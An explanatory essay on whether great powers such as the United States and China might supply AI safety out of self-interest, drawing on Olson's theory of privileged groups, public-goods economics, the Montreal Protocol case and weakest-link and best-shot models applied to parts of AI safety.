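# How great powers might supply AI safety out of self-interest

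## Public goods, privileged groups and the claim about AI safety

AI safety is protection from accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems. The term covers both being safe from these harms and the measures that keep people safe, such as tests, security rules and research. Some of the harms would cross borders, so people everywhere have a stake in AI safety, including those in countries that build no advanced AI. Economists expect problems when everybody benefits from something whether or not they contribute to it, because everybody then has a reason to leave the contributing to others.

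The usual remedy is a binding arrangement such as a tax or a treaty. But sometimes one member of a group gains so much from the good that it makes sense for that member to supply it alone, and the rest benefit without having agreed to anything. The economist Mancur Olson described this in 1965. In March 2025, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggesting that great powers might supply safety to the world out of self-interest. These powers are the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. The European Union is better described as a regulatory power, since its influence comes from the size of its market. If the suggestion is right, the world could get some AI safety without waiting for a US-China treaty.

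### Public goods, club goods and free riders

A public good is something nobody can keep others from enjoying, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. A stable climate is an international example. A public good is global if its benefits reach every country.

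Many people can use a club good at once, as they can a public good, but its owner can exclude people. Cinemas are club goods, and so are satellite networks, whose operators can refuse service to other countries. Technology can change which kind a good is. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude people who have not paid.

A free rider enjoys a public good without contributing to it. Examples are Sally, if she walks home under a light Bob paid for and gives him nothing, and a country that leaves others to cut their emissions and enjoys the same climate. Free riders need not be wicked or short-sighted, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Bob and Sally each value a new radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays for all of it, he loses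 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same is true for Sally, so they end up with no station although both wanted one. The incentive to free ride is even stronger in a large group because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a person's benefit from their own contribution may be negligible even when everyone would gain a great deal if all contributed.

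Now suppose the station costs 80 instead of 150. Bob gains 20 by paying for all of it himself, so he has a reason to build it even if he is certain that Sally will contribute nothing. The station therefore no longer depends on an agreement between them, though Bob would still rather she paid for it, since he would then gain 100.

### Olson's three kinds of group

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) built a theory of groups on this kind of difference. He defined a public good by exclusion alone: if one member of a group consumes the good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. A good is therefore always public to a particular group, and Olson noted in a footnote that one country's public good, such as military spending or tariffs, could be a "public bad" for another. He then sorted groups by what their members have reason to do.

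In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to want it even if that member has to pay for all of it. Bob and Sally form a privileged group when the station costs 80. Such a group doesn't need to organise or bargain, and Olson thought it would presumably get its good, though this wasn't certain. If several members could each afford to pay, each may hold back because they wrongly expect another to pay, but Olson doubted that they would all keep making this mistake forever.

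In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is contributing. If one member stops, the burden on the others rises noticeably, and they may stop too. Foreseeing this may or may not persuade the first member to keep contributing. Olson held that the outcome is indeterminate in theory, except that the group will not get the good without some coordination.

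A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Its members contribute only if they are forced to or receive a separate reward for doing so. Olson's example was the state. Despite the strength of patriotism, no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so governments levy taxes.

Whether a group gets its good depends on how unequal its members are as well as how many it has. A group of very unequal members is more likely to get its good than a group of equals, because one large member may receive a big enough share of the total benefit to justify paying the whole cost. The world's countries may therefore be a privileged group, rather than the latent group their number suggests, for a good in which one very large country has an enormous stake. That country will then bear a disproportionate share of the cost.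 Olson thought his analysis could help explain why large countries carried such shares of the burdens of NATO and the United Nations. The group will also tend to get less of the good than would be best for it as a whole, since the member who pays weighs the cost against only its own benefit.

### Why scientists called AI safety a global public good

In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, convened in Venice for the third time. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, and the governance scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the series with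 the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on the control of nuclear weapons. (He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance.)

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. Because the risks are global, it argues, states must recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing the risks together. It asks them to cooperate on safety separately from their wider contest over AI capabilities. It also proposes an international body of safety authorities, a duty on developers to make a convincing case that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it, and funds for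 independent research. It suggests that states could hold one another to common standards by making market access depend on compliance. In China, Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) used the phrase "global public good" in its headline.

The reasoning is plausible for catastrophes but weaker for ordinary failures. A faulty diagnostic program harms the patients of the hospitals that use it, and a hospital that repairs its own copy protects its own patients and few others. The Venice participants also went from a shared danger to the need for shared action without asking which of Olson's groups the world resembles. The argument about great powers starts from the same shared danger, but its conclusion is that if one state's stake is large enough, the world may get at least some of the good without shared action.

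### The good and the tools that produce it

Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as themselves non-rivalrous and non-excludable. The participants used neither term. The reading also blurs the distinction between a public good and the tools that produce it, which Blomquist and colleagues draw well a page later.

The public good is freedom from AI accidents and misuse. If no AI system helps anybody start a pandemic, everyone benefits, whether or not their government spent anything on prevention. The tools for achieving it include test suites, monitoring software, security practices, computing power and trained staff, and many of these are excludable or rivalrous. For example, a company can keep its tests secret, and an expert examining one model can't examine another at the same time. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries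 may want to keep such tools private to preserve a technological advantage, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

The ability to keep safety tools secret both supports and weakens the case for self-interested supply. Suppose that American officials have a secret test for whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon, and that a company holds back a model because it failed. People in Brazil and China are safer, even though neither country has the test. So a state can supply part of the good while keeping the tool to itself. But Chinese developers then lack the test when they release their own models, which leaves everyone less protected, including Americans. How serious this is depends on whether the kind of safety in question is a best-shot good, where the largest single effort determines the level of protection, or a weakest-link good, where the smallest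 effort does.

### The passage on great powers

Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to great powers in three sentences, in the last of four advantages they list for thinking about AI safety as a public good. They write that great powers might contribute to AI safety "even while acting independently". For example, a great power might establish and enforce standards that primarily serve its own interests, while keeping its technological advantages. But they warn that uncoordinated decisions may still feed a race between great powers, and that this race may reduce the AI safety their separate actions produce.

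Earlier in the same list they argue that domestic measures by single states could leave the world with too little of the good. The two points are compatible, because a great power may supply some safety but far from enough, as Olson's theory would predict.

None of this is evidence that states behave this way. The passage gives no example of a state that did, and the paper as a whole is a research agenda that avoids specific policy advice. Blomquist and colleagues published it through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that takes no institutional position on policy, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its sixteen authors caution that not all of them agree with every point.

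Blomquist and colleagues also use the term "privileged group" differently from Olson. They write that *states* may act as a privileged group, meaning actors with the resources and the incentive to provide a good whatever others do. For Olson, the group is everyone who shares in the good, including free riders, and it is privileged because it contains such an actor. In his usage, the group would be all the world's countries, and the provider within it would be a country such as the United States.

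Treating the two great powers as the group is misleading. It suggests that they act together, when each decides for itself and may well wait for the other, and it leaves out the countries that receive the standard. The word "privileged" can also mislead, because in ordinary English it suggests a special rank or a right to lead, whereas Olson used it to describe an incentive. A state that provides a good because it benefits from doing so has not shown generosity or earned a right to govern others. Olson gave a similar caution when he wrote that small members tend to "exploit" the great one, adding that no general moral conclusions can follow from a purely logical analysis. The theory leaves open whether the arrangement would be fair to the states that write no standards.

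### The argument in six premises

The argument needs six premises. The first two take their form from Olson's theory. The other four are needed because Blomquist and colleagues describe a route in which safety comes through standards, and the state behind those standards wants to keep its technological lead over a rival. A standard is a stated requirement for how people build, test or use AI, whether voluntary or backed by law. A technological lead is the distance, in time or capability, between one country's best AI systems and its rival's.

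1. A great power gains more from some AI safety than that safety costs it. The word "some" does a lot of work here. IDAIS wanted research funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development (a third, in the version that Gardels printed), and no state has to go anywhere near that for the premise to hold. It only has to find some measures worth buying with no help from anybody else.

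2. One state's effort can protect others. A government that secures only its own power grid against AI-assisted hackers has bought a national good. The premise holds where the harm would have started with the provider's own models and spread abroad, or where the provider produces knowledge that developers elsewhere can use.

3. A standard that serves its author can also deliver safety. A testing rule might favour domestic firms and reduce the risk of a catastrophe at the same time. It might also just favour domestic firms, and then other countries would be looking at one of Olson's public bads.

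4. The author can get others to follow the standard. The author's own companies come first, and if they build the most dangerous models, their compliance already protects people abroad. Foreign developers are harder to reach. The Venice participants thought of market access as a lever for states acting in concert, but a single state with a large enough market could try to pull it alone.

5. The author can do all this without losing its lead. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, or needs capable systems to carry out, so a state that publishes its methods may be helping its rival to catch up. If it would lose more in this way than it gains in safety, the incentive in the first premise disappears.

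6. The rival's response does not cancel the gain. This is the premise that the warning about racing puts in doubt. If Chinese leaders take an American standard for a bid for advantage and tell their laboratories to hurry, or the other way round, careless work in one country can undo what careful work in the other achieved. The first five premises could all be true and the world could still end up less safe than before.

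## When one state will pay for a public good alone

Under the first premise, a state will pay for a safety measure alone if its own benefit exceeds the measure's full cost. Benefits to other countries don't count. The cost includes everything the state gives up, such as the sales its companies lose while they test a model for longer. The benefit is only what the measure adds, so a government gains nothing by paying for tests that companies would run anyway.

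The state must also be able to supply the good by itself. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of that name, gives the example of a missile system that could push an asteroid off course. Few countries could build one, but any that could would gain more than it spent, and it couldn't save itself without saving everyone else.

### Why the provider stops too early

A state can buy more or less of most kinds of safety, so it also has to decide how much to buy. A self-interested state keeps spending until the last dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit. At that point its marginal benefit, the benefit of one more unit, equals the marginal cost.

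The best stopping point for the world comes later. One more unit of a public good benefits every country at once, so the world's gain from it is the sum of all the countries' gains. If MB is a country's marginal benefit and MC is the marginal cost, the social optimum is the level of the good at which

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Paul Samuelson derived this condition in 1954. A provider acting alone, say country 1, stops where MB₁ = MC. The other countries would still benefit from more of the good at that point, so the sum on the left exceeds MC. Olson expected privileged groups to undersupply the good in this way.

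In an invented example, an AI accident would cost the world $2 trillion, and a $10 billion testing programme would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The world gains $20 billion on average, twice what the programme costs. A state that would bear 60% of the loss gains $12 billion, so it will pay for the programme alone and still come out $2 billion ahead. A state that would bear 40% gains only $8 billion, so it won't pay for the programme alone.

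In this example, a state will pay alone only if it would bear more than half the loss. In general, a state will pay alone only if its share of the world's benefit exceeds the cost. A state that would bear a quarter of the loss, roughly the American share of world output, would pay alone only for measures whose benefit to the world is more than four times their cost.

Suppose that a second $10 billion programme would cut the chance by a further 0.7 points, less than the first because the easier problems have already been dealt with. The world would gain $14 billion, which is more than the programme costs. But the state with 60% of the loss would gain only $8.4 billion, so it would not pay for the programme alone. The two states could split the bill. If the larger paid $6 billion and the smaller $4 billion, they would come out ahead by $2.4 billion and $1.6 billion respectively. But this would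 require an agreement, and self-interested supply was appealing because it did not require one.

The larger state may also have a reason to wait. If the smaller state bought the first programme for its own reasons, the larger would have only the second left to buy, and would not buy it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) describes the same pattern in pollution. When each extra tonne does more damage than the last, a state gains by cutting less when others cut more.

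### Private gains alongside the public good

The larger state might still pay for the second programme if it gained something from it that other countries did not. Suppose that running the programme also lets it set the standard for testing, and that its companies gain $2 billion because their products already comply. Its total gain is now $10.4 billion, so it pays. The other countries receive $5.6 billion worth of safety without spending anything.

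The economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed the general version of this idea, the joint-products model, in the 1980s. In the simplest model of public goods, a contribution produces one thing, which everybody shares. In their model, a single activity can produce several things, some public and some private to the contributor. An army, for example, helps deter attacks on a country's allies, but it also guards the country's own coast and provides flood relief at home. The contributor compares the cost with its private benefit plus its own share of the public benefit.

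A private benefit weakens the incentive to free ride, because a state that waits for another to act gets only the public benefit. If another country writes the standard, the $2 billion goes to that country's companies. So where the private gain is large, states that might have waited for one another may instead compete to go first.

The private gain gives the larger state a reason to fund the safety work only if the gain depends on that work. If the state could set the standard without running the second programme, it would take the $2 billion and save the $10 billion. Even when the gain does depend on the safety work, the state may not choose the safest option. Suppose it could write a different standard at the same cost, worth $5 billion to its companies, that cut the chance of an accident by only 0.45 points. Its share of the safety benefit would be $5.4 billion and its total gain again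 $10.4 billion, so it would have no reason to prefer the safer standard. But the safety benefit to the whole world would now be $9 billion, less than the cost of the programme. A joint product can therefore lead a state to fund what is mostly industrial policy, as well as safety that nobody would otherwise buy.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-documented case of a state meeting the provider's condition is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying it. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFCs by 1998.

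*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates of what the United States would gain and spend. Sunstein took the figures from Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). Monetary amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the last two rows give the projected ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
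|---|---|---|---|
| US benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| US costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| US net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If these figures are roughly right, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. With the other countries taking part, the ratio was about 170 to 1. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does badly without a binding agreement. He places the case within the literature on hegemons, dominant powers that supply public goods by themselves.

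The ozone rows are less encouraging. American cuts alone would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss by 2050 and almost none of it by 2100, because the EPA expected other countries to produce a growing share of emissions. Several decades of partial protection were still easily worth the $21 billion cost to Americans. The participation of other countries was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States, which helps explain why it pushed so hard for a treaty.

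The ratio was so favourable partly because the projected harm was so large. The benefits were based on a projection of more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, which a 50% cut in CFCs would reduce to 200,000. The analysts also discounted future benefits at a fairly low rate, so deaths in the distant future still counted for a lot. Sunstein acknowledges that critics could question the numbers, and that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. But even a tenth of the estimated benefits would have exceeded the cost several times over.

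Barrett points out in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that replacing CFCs was also fairly cheap, and that the companies making them were the best placed to make the replacements. As a joint product, the treaty gave these companies a new market in place of the one it closed. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, was keener to develop substitutes if it could sell them abroad, and European officials suspected that American firms had already developed some in secret. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable".

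The United States did act alone to some extent. In 1978 it banned CFCs in most spray cans, years before any treaty, and American production of aerosols fell by nearly 95%. But the ban was cheap and had broad public support. Under the Reagan administration, little more happened until 1983, when American negotiators began asking other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing. Nobody knows whether the United States would have halved all its CFCs without a treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the State Department saw unilateral controls as a danger and expected the courts to impose them on American industry if the talks failed. Officials did not want the United States to pay alone, even with benefits estimated at 65 times the costs.

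Economists also disagree about how much the treaty achieved. Many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than it required, and some researchers concluded that it only formalized what self-interested states would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* concludes that the treaty did change what states did. It estimates how CFC production varied with countries' incomes between 1976 and 1988, before the treaty took effect, and projects that relationship forward to estimate production without cooperation. Sunstein adds that some of the early cuts may have been made because governments expected the treaty. Poorer countries didn't think the cuts were worth making for their own benefit, and richer countries set up a fund, initially of $400 million, to help them pay.

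By contrast, the United States refused to ratify the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which prominent analyses found would cost far more than the country would gain. The United States thus led on one atmospheric problem and held back on another, as the provider's condition would predict. Two cases can't prove that the condition explains American conduct, particularly since American industry accepted the first treaty and fought the second. But they make it hard to explain that conduct by a general taste for leadership or a general dislike of treaties.

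### An experiment with privileged groups

Economists can repeat a public goods problem in a laboratory with different payoffs, which nobody can do with the ozone negotiations. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) put 81 people at the University of Amsterdam into groups of three that stayed together for ten periods. Each period, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot.

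In a normal group, each token in the pot paid 0.5 tokens to every member, so a contributor lost half a token for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gained half a token. In a privileged group, one member chosen at random received 1.5 tokens for every token in the pot, and the other two received 0.5. The high-benefit member made money by contributing everything, whatever the others did. In some groups of each kind, after seeing what everyone had contributed, a member could punish another by spending one token to take three away from them.

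The table shows average contributions per period, in tokens. The most a group could contribute was 60.

| | Normal groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, no punishment | 12.63 | 26.04 |
| Whole group, with punishment | 47.19 | 37.08 |
| Each low-benefit member, no punishment | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Each low-benefit member, with punishment | 15.73 | 9.32 |
| High-benefit member, no punishment | – | 17.03 |
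| High-benefit member, with punishment | – | 18.43 |

Without punishment, Olson's theory predicted behavior fairly well. Privileged groups contributed twice as much as normal ones, and nearly all of the difference came from the high-benefit member. Contributions fell over time in both kinds of group. By the last period, normal groups were contributing almost nothing, while privileged groups averaged 20.37 tokens, about what they would contribute if one member gave everything and the other two gave nothing.

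The high-benefit members gave 17 tokens on average rather than the 20 that the theory predicts, even though holding back cost them money. Reuben and Riedl found that these members gave less after periods in which the other two had given less. They seem to have been punishing free riders in the only way they could. This pattern disappeared in the groups that could punish directly.

Punishment nearly quadrupled contributions in the normal groups but added only 11 tokens in the privileged groups. The normal groups then had the higher average contribution (47.19 versus 37.08), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). The experiment therefore suggests that privileged groups lose their advantage when members can punish, but it doesn't show that they do worse than normal groups.

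Reuben and Riedl trace this to how members punished and how they responded to being punished. High-benefit members largely ignored who had contributed more or less when they imposed fines, except that they punished far less when everyone gave everything. Low-benefit members who had given nothing raised their contributions after being fined, but only by about half as much as free riders in normal groups. The likely reason is a disagreement about fairness. A large contribution can look selfish when the contributor profits from it, and a fine from that person can look undeserved.

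The payoffs help explain this reaction. If the high-benefit member contributes 20 tokens and the others nothing, all three finish the period with 30. If everyone contributes everything, the high-benefit member finishes with 90 and the other two still have 30, so the high-benefit member receives the whole gain from their cooperation. In a normal group, full cooperation takes every member from 20 tokens to 30. In the experiment, the small could exploit the great, in Olson's terms, only when punishment was impossible. When punishment was possible, high-benefit members earned an average of 52 tokens a period instead of 42, while low-benefit members earned 24 instead of 28.5.

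The experiment's exact numbers don't apply to states. Each condition had only six to eight groups, and the participants were anonymous people who earned an average of €13.76. They couldn't negotiate or offer one another payments, and they all had the same power to punish, unlike the United States and Kenya. Each token was also worth as much as the one before, so the experiment left out the diminishing returns that stop a provider from buying the second programme. It also tested only a good whose level depends on the total of everyone's contributions. Reuben and Riedl note that where the best single effort sets the level, a privileged group should in theory largely avoid the shortage.

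The resistance to punishment seems more likely to carry over, since it depends on who gains from compliance. If one state benefits most from a safety rule and also punishes others for breaking it, the others may see the rule as a demand for tribute. The Montreal Protocol also threatened trade restrictions against countries that stayed outside, but it paid poorer countries for the extra cost of complying. The parties never had to carry out the threat. Barrett argues in the Policy Exchange book that it had legitimacy because every party had a say in it.

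### When a government misjudges the risk

Unlike the provider described so far, a real government has to estimate what it stands to gain, and a small error can change its decision. In the invented example, the state that bears 60% of the loss pays for the first programme because the programme cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If its officials estimate the reduction at 0.8 points, the expected gain falls from $12 billion to $9.6 billion and the state doesn't pay. Delay also lowers the value of the gain. If the accident would happen seven years from now and the treasury discounts future benefits by 3% a year, the $12 billion is worth less than $10 billion today. A minister who cares mainly about the next election will discount it far more steeply.

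Officials had better information about ozone loss than they now have about AI risk. As early as 1971, scientists had suggested that a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. No comparably well-grounded figure exists for how much a testing programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

A correct estimate wouldn't guarantee action either. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues that national totals of costs and benefits are of limited use in predicting what the United States will do, because they don't always drive policy. The cost of a testing rule for AI would fall on a handful of companies with good access to ministers, while the benefit would be spread over the whole population. CFC producers had a replacement to sell, but an AI company that has to delay a model may not.

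This objection makes the premise harder to test but doesn't refute it. A state might meet the provider's condition and not know it. To show that a government believes it meets the condition, one would want records like those of the Reagan administration. Its Council of Economic Advisers was initially sceptical of ozone regulation. In May 1987 it estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. It assessed a further 30% cut separately, much as a provider would have to assess a second programme, and found that this would save another 78,700 lives and also appeared worth the money.

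According to the National Security Archive, the analysis helped sway undecided officials. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, overruling members of his Cabinet. It is unclear what changed his mind, though the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, credited Secretary of State George Shultz. The documents still show that the government calculated its own country's gain, found it far larger than the cost, and acted accordingly.

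For AI, the equivalent would be an official estimate of the country's own expected losses from accidents and misuse, and of how much a particular measure would reduce them. Spending would be stronger evidence than any estimate, especially if it continued after a rival refused to match it. So would a binding rule that cost the state's own leading companies money. Speeches about shared danger would be weak evidence, as would measures the state would want anyway, such as export controls, which slow down a rival whether or not they make anyone safer.

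Inaction is harder to interpret, because a state that spends little on AI safety may have too small a stake, may have underestimated the risk, or may be waiting for its rival to pay. Internal documents could show which explanation is right, but governments are slow to release them. The Council's ozone analysis, for example, first appeared in full in 2024, 37 years after it was written.

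## Which parts of AI safety one state can supply

A government can know exactly how much AI accidents would harm its country and still be unable to prevent them alone. The second premise of the argument is that one state's effort can reduce the danger abroad as well as at home. Whether this is true depends on how the efforts of different countries combine. One laboratory can invent a vaccine for the whole world, but eradicating a disease requires work in every country where it circulates.

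### How countries' efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules that matter in practice. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, and X is the amount of the good they all enjoy.

| Type of good | Amount everyone enjoys | Example |
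|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest-link | X = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | X = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ | Inventing a vaccine |

The examples come from Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same harm wherever it comes from, so only the total matters. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Once American researchers had developed polio vaccines, with money from a private charity, the whole world could use them.

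Suppose three countries contribute 1, 2 and 9 units. Everyone then gets 12 units of a summation good, 1 unit of a weakest-link good or 9 units of a best-shot good. If the largest contributor adds another unit, everyone gets one more unit of the summation good or the best-shot good. The weakest-link good stays at 1 unit, however much that country raises its own contribution.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* adds two more types of good. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the book's classification to advanced AI. Mutual restraint goods require countries not to do something. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it might have gained a military advantage. Coordination goods require countries to do the same thing. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents with traffic from neighbouring countries. Nobody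 had to force Sweden to switch, because a country gains nothing by driving on a different side from its neighbours.

These two types can overlap with Hirshleifer's three because they describe what countries have to do and whether they are tempted not to do it. The ozone layer is a summation good because its protection depends on the total cut in CFCs. Barrett also treats these cuts as a case of mutual restraint, since each country would rather keep using some CFCs while the others stopped.

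### Who pays for the best shot

A great power can supply a best-shot good without help, but Hirshleifer concluded that countries or people acting voluntarily undersupply best-shot goods more than summation goods, and weakest-link goods less. Anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the level for themselves too, so they can't free-ride on others. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, so everyone would prefer that someone else make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this theory in the laboratory and found strong support for it.

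A privileged group should largely avoid this shortage. The world seems to have been one for polio vaccines, since, according to Barrett, their benefit to Americans alone exceeded the full cost. But the provider chooses which problems get solved. No rich country had a comparable stake in vaccines against tropical diseases, and Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the poorest people. A great power that paid for AI safety research would probably start with the failures that worry its own citizens. For example, it might test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in English years before anyone tests it in Hausa.

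A large state can also help supply a weakest-link good by paying for the weaker links. Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, because it no longer had to vaccinate people against a disease it had eliminated at home long before. Poorer countries covered two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, and international assistance over about ten years came to $98 million. The United States could have paid for all of that assistance with less than one year's savings. But governments gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required (Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly"), and the campaign nearly failed. Meeting the provider's condition evidently did not lead any state to pay the whole bill.

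Money can't always repair a weak link either. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977 in Somalia, which then had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* suggests that, for reasons like this, the world probably couldn't eradicate smallpox today.

### Sorting the parts of AI safety

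AI safety includes several types of goods, so the second premise can be true of some parts but not others. The table sorts five parts by the type of good each most resembles.

| Part of AI safety | Closest type | What one state can supply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment and evaluation methods | Best-shot | The methods, but not their use abroad |
| Safeguards on released models | Weakest-link against misuse, summation against accidents | Safeguards on its own companies' models |
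| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link | Security at its own companies |
| Incident reporting | Summation for lessons, weakest-link for warnings | Reports of the incidents it knows about |
| Restraint in development | Mutual restraint | Its own restraint |

**Alignment and evaluation methods.** Alignment methods are meant to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and evaluation methods test what it can do and how it behaves. If one laboratory publishes a test that reveals when a model is hiding a dangerous ability, a second laboratory adds nothing by inventing the same test. Blomquist and colleagues cite formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, as an area where one breakthrough could benefit everyone. AI Impacts compared the technical problems of controlling very advanced AI to defence against an asteroid.

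Most research results build on many smaller ones, so the field as a whole looks more like a summation good. Blomquist and colleagues put the development of standards for safety assessment in that category. This makes little difference to a great power, which can pay for a hundred modest results as well as for one breakthrough, provided that it is willing to publish them.

**Safeguards on released models.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch those that get through. Someone who wants to misuse AI will look for the least protected model that is capable enough. If nine companies' models refuse to help with a biological weapon but a tenth company's equally capable model agrees, the nine refusals don't stop that person. This makes safeguards against misuse a weakest-link good, though only models capable of doing the harm count as links. Accidents, by contrast,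 add up across models, so a company that fixes its own unreliable model reduces the total whatever its competitors do.

**Protection of model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A thief needs only one copy, so will prefer the company with the worst security. Barrett classifies securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good, and securing weights is closely similar when several companies hold models of similar capability. When one company is well ahead, no other company has an equivalent model to steal, so the leading company's government can protect everyone from the theft of the most capable model by making sure that company is secure.

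**Incident reporting.** Each report of a failure adds to what developers elsewhere know, so when the aim is learning, reports are a summation good. But a warning about a particular danger has to come from someone who knows about it. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. The Chinese authorities had no legal duty to report it, as Barrett explained in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Other governments could not make up for the missing warning, however diligently they reported their own outbreaks.

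**Restraint in development.** A state that stops its companies from training a dangerous model removes only the danger from that model, and it may fail to do even that if developers move their work to places with lighter rules. Blomquist and colleagues call this "regulatory flight". The danger then remains, and the state can no longer supervise the work. Similarly, when some countries limit pollution, their industries' costs rise and part of the polluting production moves to countries without limits.

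### From one discovery to many users

The United States could supply the polio vaccine alone, but eradicating polio requires every country to vaccinate. Similarly, one state can develop an AI alignment method alone, but the method protects nobody until developers use it. The comparison with asteroid defence fails at this second stage, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everybody without other countries having to act.

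In an invented example, five jurisdictions develop AI, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a major accident that would harm the whole world. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. One jurisdiction can either eliminate its own risk or develop a method that halves the risk wherever developers use it.

| What happens | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
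|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 9.6% |
| One jurisdiction removes its own risk | 7.8% |
| Only the inventor uses the new method | 8.7% |
| Four jurisdictions use the method | 5.9% |
| All five use the method | 4.9% |

A jurisdiction that made its own AI perfectly safe would lower the world's risk by less than two percentage points. A method only half as effective would lower the risk about two and a half times as much if everyone used it. If only its inventor used it, the method would lower the risk less than perfect safety at home would.

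Using the method may also cost companies money, for instance because it makes models slower or delays their release. Suppose that four jurisdictions have adopted it, and that adoption by the fifth would lower the chance of an accident by almost one percentage point. If an accident would again cost $2 trillion, the fifth jurisdiction's adoption is worth about $19 billion a year to the world, but just under $1 billion to a jurisdiction that would bear 5% of the loss. Such a jurisdiction will refuse if the method costs its companies $2 billion, even though the invention is free. Every user has to meet the provider's condition again, so even after one country discovers the method, how safe the world becomes depends on the least willing users.

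With risks as low as 2%, the combined risk is close to the sum of the five separate risks, so each adopter makes about the same difference. The weakest link matters most when one jurisdiction is much more dangerous than the others. If the fifth jurisdiction had a 90% chance of an accident, the combined chance would be 91%, and perfect safety in the other four would reduce it only to 90%. Misuse can follow this pattern too, because criminals can seek out the least safe model.

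The last country to eliminate smallpox had a strong reason to finish the job, since eradication would let it stop vaccinating. By contrast, the fifth jurisdiction to adopt the safety method gains roughly what it would have gained by adopting it first, so the others' progress gives it no extra reason to join. AI safety can thus share the main drawback of weakest-link goods, dependence on the least careful participant, but lack the incentive that makes some of them easier to supply.

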